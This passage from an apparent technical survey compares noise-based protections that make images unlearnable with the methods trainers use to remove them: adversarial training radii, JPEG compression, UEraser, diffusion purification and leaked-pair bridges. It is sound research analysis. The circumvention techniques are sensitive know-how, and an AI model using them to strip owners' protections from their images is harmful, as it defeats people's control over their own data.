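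Estimating mutual information between lists of hundreds of numbers takes an impractical amount of data, so Zhu and colleagues used sliced mutual information instead. This method projects each list of features onto a random direction, estimates the mutual information between the two resulting numbers, and averages over 2,000 pairs of directions. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) showed that sliced mutual information saturates easily and can miss increases in dependence. In some cases it did worse than an ordinary correlation coefficient. Zhu and colleagues found the same overall trend with four estimators, but they applied all four after slicing, so the agreement doesn't rule out an error from the slicing.

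Their theoretical link between mutual information and accuracy is also weak. Under further Gaussian assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the error on clean data that rises as mutual information falls. A higher upper bound doesn't show that the error itself rises, so they would need a lower bound on the error to show that low mutual information damages a network.

### What the guarantee is worth at 8/255

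Real networks at 8/255 have a high adversarial error even on clean data. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Wang and colleagues' experiments withstood attacks on only about 70% of its clean training images. If it did the same on a released dataset, Theorem 1 would guarantee only about 70% accuracy on the original training images. The network's test accuracy is 70.56% with MI-UE and 75.72% with EntF.

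So neither result conflicts with the theorem, which covers only the training images, and the noise could lower accuracy without raising the adversarial risk above its usual level. It is more puzzling that most other noise does so little damage at equal radii, when the bound would allow much more. Adversarial training usually recovers nearly all the accuracy when images carry a false signal, but this is an empirical regularity about networks and natural images, which the theorem doesn't imply.

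EntF seems to be an exception to the pattern because it damages the true signal. It is less clear how MI-UE works, but several findings suggest that it mainly adds a false signal. A linear classifier identifies the class from MI-UE's noise alone 99.89% of the time. When only the airplanes in CIFAR-10 carried MI-UE noise, the network recognised no clean airplanes but still scored 95.1% on the other classes. Error-minimising noise has a similar effect.

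The photographs also remain usable under the noise. JPEG compression, which blurs fine detail, raised accuracy on MI-UE data to 81.35% when applied before standard training, compared with 82.71% for clean images treated the same way. Milder compression gave 85.26%, slightly more than adversarial training at 8/255 achieves on clean data. Compression could hardly have recovered the true signal if the noise had destroyed it. Removing ten linear directions from the images, by contrast, gave only 19.29%, so MI-UE is not a handful of fixed class patterns, even though a linear classifier can separate it.

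A false signal should lose its value when the trainer can reverse it, and it usually does. The noise that Liu and colleagues crafted with linear classifiers, also at 8/255, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points at a training radius of 2/255 but by only 1.3 points at 8/255, where MI-UE lowered it by 14.5. MI-UE's noise may cause the approximate search to miss the images on which the false signal fails, so that training never includes them. The network may also memorise the attacked training images and generalise badly, or it may still rely partly on the false signal because the features that remain useful under perturbations of up to 8/255 are so weak.

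Two measurements on a network trained at 8/255 would help to tell these explanations apart. If a much stronger attack than the one used in training produces a far higher adversarial error on the released training images, the search was misled. If accuracy is high on the clean originals of those images but low on the test set, the problem is generalisation.

### Raising the Bayes error

The most explicit attempt to damage the true signal is a method by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution,

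$$\mathbb E_x\big[1-\max_c p(y=c\mid x)\big].$$

If 70% of the images that look exactly like $x$ are cats and 30% are dogs, the best guess is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. No classifier can do better on those images, so a protector who could raise this error rate would lower the best accuracy that any training method can reach.

Nobody can observe the true probabilities, so the protector estimates them from neighbouring images. Each of the other images adds weight to its own label, and the weight grows with its similarity to $x$. Suppose $x$ shows a cat, and its neighbours are two cats with similarities 0.9 and 0.6 and a dog with similarity 0.3. The cats have 1.5 of the total weight of 1.8, so the estimated error at $x$ is 17%. If the noise changes the similarities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the cats have 0.9 of 1.5 and the estimated error is 40%. The protector changes all images, within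 8/255, to raise the average estimated error. For photographs, the similarities come from the features of a ResNet-18 instead of the raw pixels. On CIFAR-10 the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

The guarantees are weaker than the word "provably" in the title suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, the procedure never lowers the estimate. They also prove that the estimate converges to the true Bayes error as the number of images grows. But the error term contains a factor $1/\sigma^{d/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the similarity function and $d$ is the number of features. ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the factor is about $10^{77}$, too large for any dataset to offset.

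A simpler objection is that people can still label the protected photographs, so a classifier with a low error on them exists and their true Bayes error must be small. The overlap between classes rose only as one particular network represents them. The theory also doesn't match the results after standard training. A Bayes error of 0.245 would still allow 75% accuracy, but the network trained on the protected images reached 28.12% on clean ones. Something besides class overlap must account for most of that loss, perhaps a false signal that the optimisation produces as a by-product.

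Unlike other noise, Bayes-error noise can make a partly protected dataset worse for training than its clean part alone. A network trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised this to 92.51%, but adding it with Bayes-error noise lowered it to 69.68%. Across different mixtures, Bayes-error noise lowered accuracy by about 8 points more than error-minimising noise and 9 more than EntF, all under standard training. If the protected cats share features with the clean dogs, for example, they may act like wrongly labelled images and interfere with what the network learns from the clean half. This effect would matter more than the theorem to an owner who controls only part of a dataset.

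Under adversarial training the network reached 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples. Their clean baseline of about 95% comes from standard training, so the difference includes the accuracy that adversarial training loses on any data. The 21.5% figure is also closer to the relative drop than to the difference of about 20.6 percentage points.

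The main text gives no training radius for this experiment, so it isn't clear whether the result belongs with those at equal radii. How much of the drop is due to the noise depends on the radius. In the ResNet-18 studies discussed so far, adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 80.6% to 85.2% accuracy at 8/255 and 88.3% to 92.6% at 2/255. If Zhang and colleagues trained at 8/255, the noise lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points, which is comparable to the drop from EntF. If they trained at 2/255, it lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points, far less than the 75-point drop from MI-UE at that radius.

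## Choosing a training radius when the protector's is unknown

Most of the experiments so far fixed the size of the noise and varied the training radius. But a trainer who collects photographs from the internet doesn't know whether anyone has protected them, by which method, or with how much noise. Most published methods use 8/255, but a protector can choose another size. If the training radius is too small, the model can end up close to guessing, while a larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

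### What the radius costs on unprotected data

Zhu et al. and Fu et al. each trained ResNet-18 on clean images at several radii. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, with a dash where a group did not report a radius.

| Training radius | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Fu and colleagues | ImageNet subset, Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
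| 0 (standard training) | 94.45 | 94.66 | 76.27 | 80.66 |
| 1/255 | – | 93.74 | 71.90 | 76.20 |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 92.37 | 68.91 | 72.52 |
| 3/255 | – | 90.90 | 66.45 | 69.68 |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 89.51 | 64.50 | 66.62 |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | – | – | – |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by about 1.2 points for each extra 1/255 of training radius. A radius of 4/255 lowers accuracy by about 5 points on CIFAR-10, 12 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the ImageNet subset. On the two datasets with 100 classes, even the first 1/255 reduces accuracy by more than four points. At 8/255, Tao and colleagues measured 56.15% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, about 20 points below standard training. The relative increase in error, however, is larger on CIFAR-10, where a radius of 4/255 doubles the error rate (from 5.3% to 10.5%), than on CIFAR-100, where it raises the error rate by only half.

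Part of the loss comes from discarding useful features, like the weak but genuine ones that adversarial training removed in the toy problem. Distinguishing 100 classes probably depends more on faint details than distinguishing ten does. Image size may also matter, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so changes of the same size per value can add up to a larger shift in the network's output.

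Adversarial training is also harder to fit. Standard training requires the network to classify only the 50,000 training images correctly, but training at 8/255 requires it to be correct throughout a box around each image, up to 16 pixel levels wide in each of 3,072 dimensions. In Wang and colleagues' ADVIN experiments, ResNet-18 managed this for only about 70% of its clean training images.

The accuracy lost to adversarial training also depends on the network. With adversarial training at 4/255 on clean CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues measured 91.21% for a wide ResNet, 89.51% for ResNet-18 and 83.27% for DenseNet-121. With standard training, Zhu and colleagues found all three between 94.45% and 96.03%. A trainer can therefore recover a point or two with a wider network, which takes more computation.

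### The worst case at each radius

Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ten kinds of protected CIFAR-10 data, with a stated protection radius of 8/255. Six of the ten protections were not designed to withstand adversarial training: error-minimising noise, adversarial poisons, NTGA, autoregressive noise, TUE and GUE. The table gives the lowest accuracy among those six and among all ten, and lists the protection that produced each.

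| Training radius | Clean data | Lowest of the six ordinary protections | Lowest of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.45 | 11.21 (adversarial poisons) | 9.95 (MI-UE) |
| 2/255 | 91.95 | 17.66 (GUE) | 17.39 (MI-UE) |
| 4/255 | 89.77 | 71.21 (GUE) | 29.77 (SEM) |
| 6/255 | 87.54 | 85.42 (error-minimising) | 45.55 (MI-UE) |
| 8/255 | 85.10 | 82.70 (adversarial poisons) | 70.56 (MI-UE) |

A trainer who expects only ordinary shortcuts does best at 6/255, three quarters of the protection radius. Accuracy is then at least 85.42% on all six protections, about two points below training on clean data. At 4/255, GUE still does a lot of damage. At 8/255, the larger radius removes little more noise and lowers accuracy on clean data by another 2.4 points. The 4/255 radius is better only for a trainer willing to ignore GUE, since accuracy on the other five protections averages 88.0% there, compared with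 86.1% at 6/255.

A trainer who expects the strongest protection should choose 8/255, because moving from 6/255 to 8/255 raises accuracy on MI-UE by 25 points. REM and SEM have lost most of their effect by 6/255, so a trainer facing only those two would not need the larger radius.

Suppose the data are protected with MI-UE with probability $p$ and otherwise with one of the six ordinary protections, each equally likely. Moving from 6/255 to 8/255 gains 25.0 points on MI-UE and loses an average of 2.1 points on the others. Training at 8/255 is therefore better when $25.0\,p>2.1\,(1-p)$, or when $p$ exceeds about 8%.

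Raising the training radius above 8/255 offers little benefit against noise of this size. In the REM experiments by Zhang, Song and colleagues, accuracy on clean data fell by about nine points when the radius rose from 8/255 to 12/255. A similar drop would leave Zhu and colleagues' network at about 76% on clean data, with little room to improve on 70.56%. The reason to use a larger radius is robustness to attacks at test time, which can require a radius well above the protector's.

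The table also applies only if the protector stayed within 8/255. When Fu and colleagues doubled the noise to 16/255, training at 8/255 no longer restored full accuracy, even on ordinary error-minimising noise. A trainer who doesn't know the size of the noise has no radius that is sure to be large enough to counter it and small enough to keep clean accuracy high.

### Finding out more about the data

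A trainer who has a small set of clean, labelled photographs can train at several radii, measure each model's accuracy on the photographs and keep the best. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the best radius was zero for EntF, 2/255 for autoregressive noise and TUE, 4/255 for adversarial poisons and NTGA, 6/255 for error-minimising noise, SEM and GUE, and 8/255 for REM and MI-UE. Using the best radius for each of the ten protections gives an average accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 82.3% for always using 8/255. The 86.8% figure is slightly optimistic because it uses the test images to choose the radius. The largest gain is on EntF, from 75.72% to 91.96%, and there is no gain on MI-UE.

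The photographs must be clean, because a model that has learned only the noise also scores well on held-out protected images. The number needed depends on how small a difference in accuracy the trainer has to detect. With 100 photographs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points, enough to tell 45% from 70% but not 86% from 88%. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error near 86% is 1.1 points. A trainer with 5,000 should also train on them, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% by training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone, 12 points more than adversarial training at 8/255 gets from 50,000 MI-UE images.

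A trainer with no clean photographs can use a linear classifier to check for protection with little compute. Zhu and colleagues fitted one to each kind of protected CIFAR-10 image and measured how much of its own training data it labelled correctly. It scored 47.99% on clean images, at least 95% on error-minimising noise, NTGA, TUE, GUE and MI-UE, and above 80% on REM and SEM. Such a high score on photographs is a strong sign of protection and a reason to use a large radius. Only adversarial poisons (56.96%) and autoregressive noise (48.13%) came near the clean score, and for both, as for clean data, training with a radius of 4/255 gives 88% to 90% test accuracy. A trainer who finds nothing unusual can therefore use 4/255 and gain about five points over 8/255. However, the test didn't cover EntF, and the trainer has to know roughly what a linear classifier scores on ordinary photographs of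 the same kind.

The worst-case table also assumes that every image carries noise, which is unlikely for a collection gathered from many owners. Fu and colleagues trained on versions of CIFAR-10 in which different shares of the images carried REM noise of 8/255, crafted to resist adversarial training at 4/255. The table below gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Share of images protected with REM | Training radius 2/255 | Training radius 4/255 |
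|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.37 | 89.51 |
| 20% | 92.36 | 89.60 |
| 40% | 90.22 | 89.34 |
| 60% | 88.45 | 89.61 |
| 80% | 82.98 | 88.09 |
| 100% | 30.69 | 48.16 |

The smaller radius is better until about half the images carry the noise. With ordinary error-minimising noise, it is still better when 80% of the images carry it (91.14% against 89.10%). Someone who scrapes the work of thousands of people, a few of whom protect it, needs a much smaller radius than someone who downloads one fully protected dataset.

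### Methods that need no radius

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of some step. If the step is 40, strengths of 37 and 43 both become 40, so rounding erases a protector's change from 37 to 43. Rounding also sets a strength of 15 to zero, which is how compression loses fine detail. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

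*Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced UEraser, which keeps the min-max idea of adversarial training but searches over random image edits instead of small pixel changes within a radius. The trainer makes five random versions of each image, with distorted brightness, shuffled colour channels and common edits such as rotation, and trains on the version with the highest loss. After an initial phase, it makes only one version per image. These edits change pixels by far more than 8/255, but the subject stays recognisable.

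Purification rebuilds each image before training. D-VAE separates the protective noise from the photograph with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a compact code and reconstructs it. AVATAR uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images in small steps. The trainer adds random noise to mask the protective noise, and the model then removes both. LE-JCDP also uses a diffusion model, with extra steps to keep the result close to the original.

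Zhu and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The averages and lowest values below cover the eight protections they tested against every method: error-minimising noise, NTGA, autoregressive noise, REM, SEM, GUE, TUE and MI-UE. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how much clean data each purifier uses.

| Method | Clean data | Average over eight protections | Lowest of the eight | Extra clean images |
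|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.45 | 17.0 | 9.95 | None |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.10 | 83.0 | 70.56 | None |
| JPEG compression | 82.71 | 82.2 | 80.84 | None |
| UEraser | 93.28 | 82.9 | 67.14 | None |
| D-VAE | 93.29 | 89.2 | 84.86 | None |
| AVATAR | 89.15 | 86.9 | 85.13 | 50,000 |
| LE-JCDP | 92.32 | 87.6 | 84.30 | 10,000 |

JPEG compression lowers accuracy on clean data more than adversarial training at 8/255 does, but its results hardly vary across protections. Accuracy was between 80.84% and 83.10% on the eight protections, and 82.50% on adversarial poisons, which Zhu and colleagues tested separately. Against MI-UE, compressing the images gives accuracy ten points higher than adversarial training does.

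Compression also requires choosing a quality level, but a bad choice there matters less than a bad radius. Zhu and colleagues tried seven quality levels from 6 to 30 on seven protections. The lowest accuracy among those protections was 76.39% at quality 6, 81.68% at 15 and 81.50% at 30, while clean accuracy rose from 78.52% to 88.17%. Liu and colleagues, who crafted noise with linear classifiers, found that light compression lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 92.11% without compression to 90.99% at quality 90. At quality 10, it was 83.90%.

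UEraser loses only about one point of accuracy on clean data and removes the simpler protections almost completely, reaching 93.39% on NTGA and 93.32% on autoregressive noise. It does much worse on REM (69.63%), SEM (70.53%), adversarial poisons (70.65%) and MI-UE (67.14%). Qin and colleagues reported 91.02% on REM, but their REM noise seems to have been weaker, because standard training on it gave 33.12%, compared with 22.94% for Zhu and colleagues.

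D-VAE beats adversarial training at 8/255 on clean data and on all eight protections, and it needs no extra images. The case for purifiers that need clean data is weaker. AVATAR uses the 50,000 images of the unprotected training set, and anyone who had those could train on them directly. LE-JCDP uses the 10,000 clean test images, so the model that repairs the training data was trained on the same images later used to evaluate the result. Neither result is good evidence of how well these methods would work for a trainer who has only protected data.

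D-VAE's advantage also shrinks on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where Wang, Lu and colleagues got 74.27% accuracy with standard training on clean images. Across nine protections, D-VAE reached between 53.82% and 63.06%. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached between 54.59% and 57.38% on eight of them. On the ninth, the one-pixel shortcut, whose changes exceed any ordinary training radius, adversarial training reached 7.59% and D-VAE reached 62.83%. Methods that don't need a training radius are safer when the protector may have ignored the usual noise limit.

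### Computing cost

Adversarial training with a ten-step search needs 11 gradient computations per update. Over 100 epochs, that makes 1,100 per image, compared with 200 for a standard run of 200 epochs. Trying four radii takes 4,400 per image, 22 times as many as the standard run.

JPEG compression takes far less computation, since the trainer compresses each image once and then trains normally. UEraser's computation falls between the two. If it uses five versions of each image per epoch for 50 epochs and one for the next 150, the network processes 400 versions per image, twice as many as in a standard run of the same length. Qin and colleagues point out that a computer can process the five versions in parallel, whereas the steps of an adversarial search must run one after another. Their fast variant uses a single random version per epoch throughout and still reached 90.78% accuracy on error-minimising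 noise, but it needed more than 150 epochs to converge, compared with about 60 for ordinary training.

Purification also requires training a generative model and running it over the whole dataset. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reviews the three families and ranks them similarly. It finds that preprocessing takes little compute but is unreliable, changing the training method is robust but takes a lot of compute, and generative purification restores the most accuracy but is hard to scale because it needs complex models and extra data.

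### Learning which edits to apply

UEraser uses three kinds of edit chosen by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, use gradients to choose from up to 18 operations. They first train a ResNet-18 on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut, then freeze it. Next they adjust a mixture of operations to raise the frozen model's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. Operations that break the shortcut raise the loss most, so the mixture shifts towards them.

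On error-minimising noise, the learned edits reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same operations and 83.88% for UEraser under the same training schedule. Those edits failed on autoregressive noise, reaching 22.10% against UEraser's 89.36%. A trainer could avoid this mismatch by learning the edits on the data at hand, and would not need to know the protection. When Dang, Sura and Xiong did this for NTGA, accuracy rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, four points below UEraser. They did not test REM, SEM or MI-UE, where UEraser is weakest and an alternative would be most useful.

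### Starting from a pretrained model

Many trainers start with a network already trained on a large photograph collection, rather than with random parameters, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own images. Such a network already has features for shapes and textures, so the protective noise loses the advantage of being learned first.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise and reached 66% accuracy, compared with 22% for a network trained from scratch. Enlarging the images to the size the pretrained network expects explained only part of the gain, since a network trained from scratch on enlarged images reached 34%. Fine-tuning with UEraser gave about 95%, as good as standard training on clean images.

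Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested more protections in *When Priors Backfire*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and got 61.82% accuracy with error-minimising noise, 74.46% with REM and 82.72% with TUE. Models trained from scratch on the same kinds of noise had reached only 10% to 17%. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, which supports the view that the gain comes from the pretrained features.

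The gain is uneven, though. On GUE noise, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 23.17%, while a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42%. Even on clean CIFAR-10 images, their fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached only 84.10%, about what adversarial training from scratch gives at 8/255. A trainer who fine-tunes this way loses a similar amount of clean accuracy and recovers accuracy on protected data less reliably, unless the trainer combines fine-tuning with another method, as Qin and colleagues did.

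Li and colleagues also designed BAIT, a type of noise meant to work against pretrained models. The protector trains a pretrained crafting model on the noisy images with their correct labels, then adjusts the noise so that the model classifies a picture of a frog as a truck when the "truck" pattern is added. The pattern must therefore override features that the model already has. BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%, and to 27.48% after JPEG compression at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy recovered to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. Removing a few linear directions from the images worked well on other class-wide patterns, and it might work on BAIT too, because BAIT also uses one pattern per class.

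### Purification with a few leaked pairs

If the protection tool is public, a trainer may be able to undo the protection. Wang, Lu and colleagues consider a trainer who finds a few unprotected photographs from the same source, such as older uploads or pictures somebody else took at the same party. The trainer runs them through the tool to get pairs of images before and after protection. The trainer uses these pairs to train a diffusion bridge, a model that learns to turn a protected image back into the clean one step by step, and applies it to the rest of the data.

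The method, BridgePure, needs few pairs. ResNet-18 reached 94.01% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With 500 pairs, accuracy was within one point of that on seven of nine protections, including the one-pixel shortcut, but only 84.34% on REM and 86.81% on targeted adversarial poisons. With 4,000 pairs, it was at least 92.91% on all nine. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that using 500 pairs this way restored more accuracy than adding 4,000 unprotected photographs to the protected training set.

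The method also worked on a set of faces of 100 people. Standard training on images with error-minimising noise gave 1.72% accuracy, and using 500 pairs raised this to 87.80%, almost the same as training on clean images. The reported numbers are slightly optimistic because each is the best of several settings for that protection. The larger limitation is that the trainer needs access to the tool that made the noise. If the tool is private or unknown, the trainer has to use the methods above. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services could check that users own the images they upload, which would make pairs harder to collect.

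### How much noise the protector should use

More noise is harder to remove but easier to see. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures how closely two images match by comparing the largest possible pixel value with the typical change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). A higher value means a closer match. Noise that changes every value by the full amount gives about 36 dB at 4/255, 30 dB at 8/255, 24 dB at 16/255 and 18 dB at 32/255, so each doubling lowers the ratio by about 6 dB. The ratio ignores the content of the picture, although the same noise is easier to notice on a clear sky than on grass. Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both claim that the noise is hard to see, but they support this with sample images, not with tests on viewers.

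Large noise is unnecessary against standard training. MI-UE noise of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 10.49% on CIFAR-10 and 1.16% on CIFAR-100, and noise of 16/255 reduced it only slightly further, to 9.97% and 1.09%. A protector who expects only standard training can therefore halve the noise from the usual 8/255 to 4/255, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB.

When the protector adds less noise, the trainer can use a smaller radius for adversarial training. If the protector uses 4/255, training at 4/255 covers all of the noise and lowers accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-10. If the protector uses 16/255, covering the noise lowers accuracy by about 27 points, going by Wang and colleagues' ADVIN experiments, so the extra noise harms the trainer even if the adversarial search cancels it completely.

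This pressure disappears if the trainer can use a method without a radius. In tests by Qin and colleagues, UEraser reached 89.24% accuracy on error-minimising noise of 16/255 and 84.59% at 24/255. Zhu and colleagues' strongest noise, MI-UE, lowers accuracy only to 86.18% when the trainer can pick the best defence for each protection, about eight points below standard training on clean data. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Lu and colleagues found that images from the other purifiers they tested resembled the originals less than the protected images did, although models trained on the purified images did far better.

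Newer protections try to withstand these methods without using more noise. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes noise spread across spatial frequencies, from coarse shading to fine texture, so filtering out one band does not remove it. On CIFAR-10 it reportedly kept accuracy low, often near chance, under augmentation, adversarial training and purification, including D-VAE. Training on unprotected images processed with D-VAE still reportedly gave 93.29% accuracy. If other groups confirm these results, D-VAE's lead over adversarial training will hold only for the older protections.
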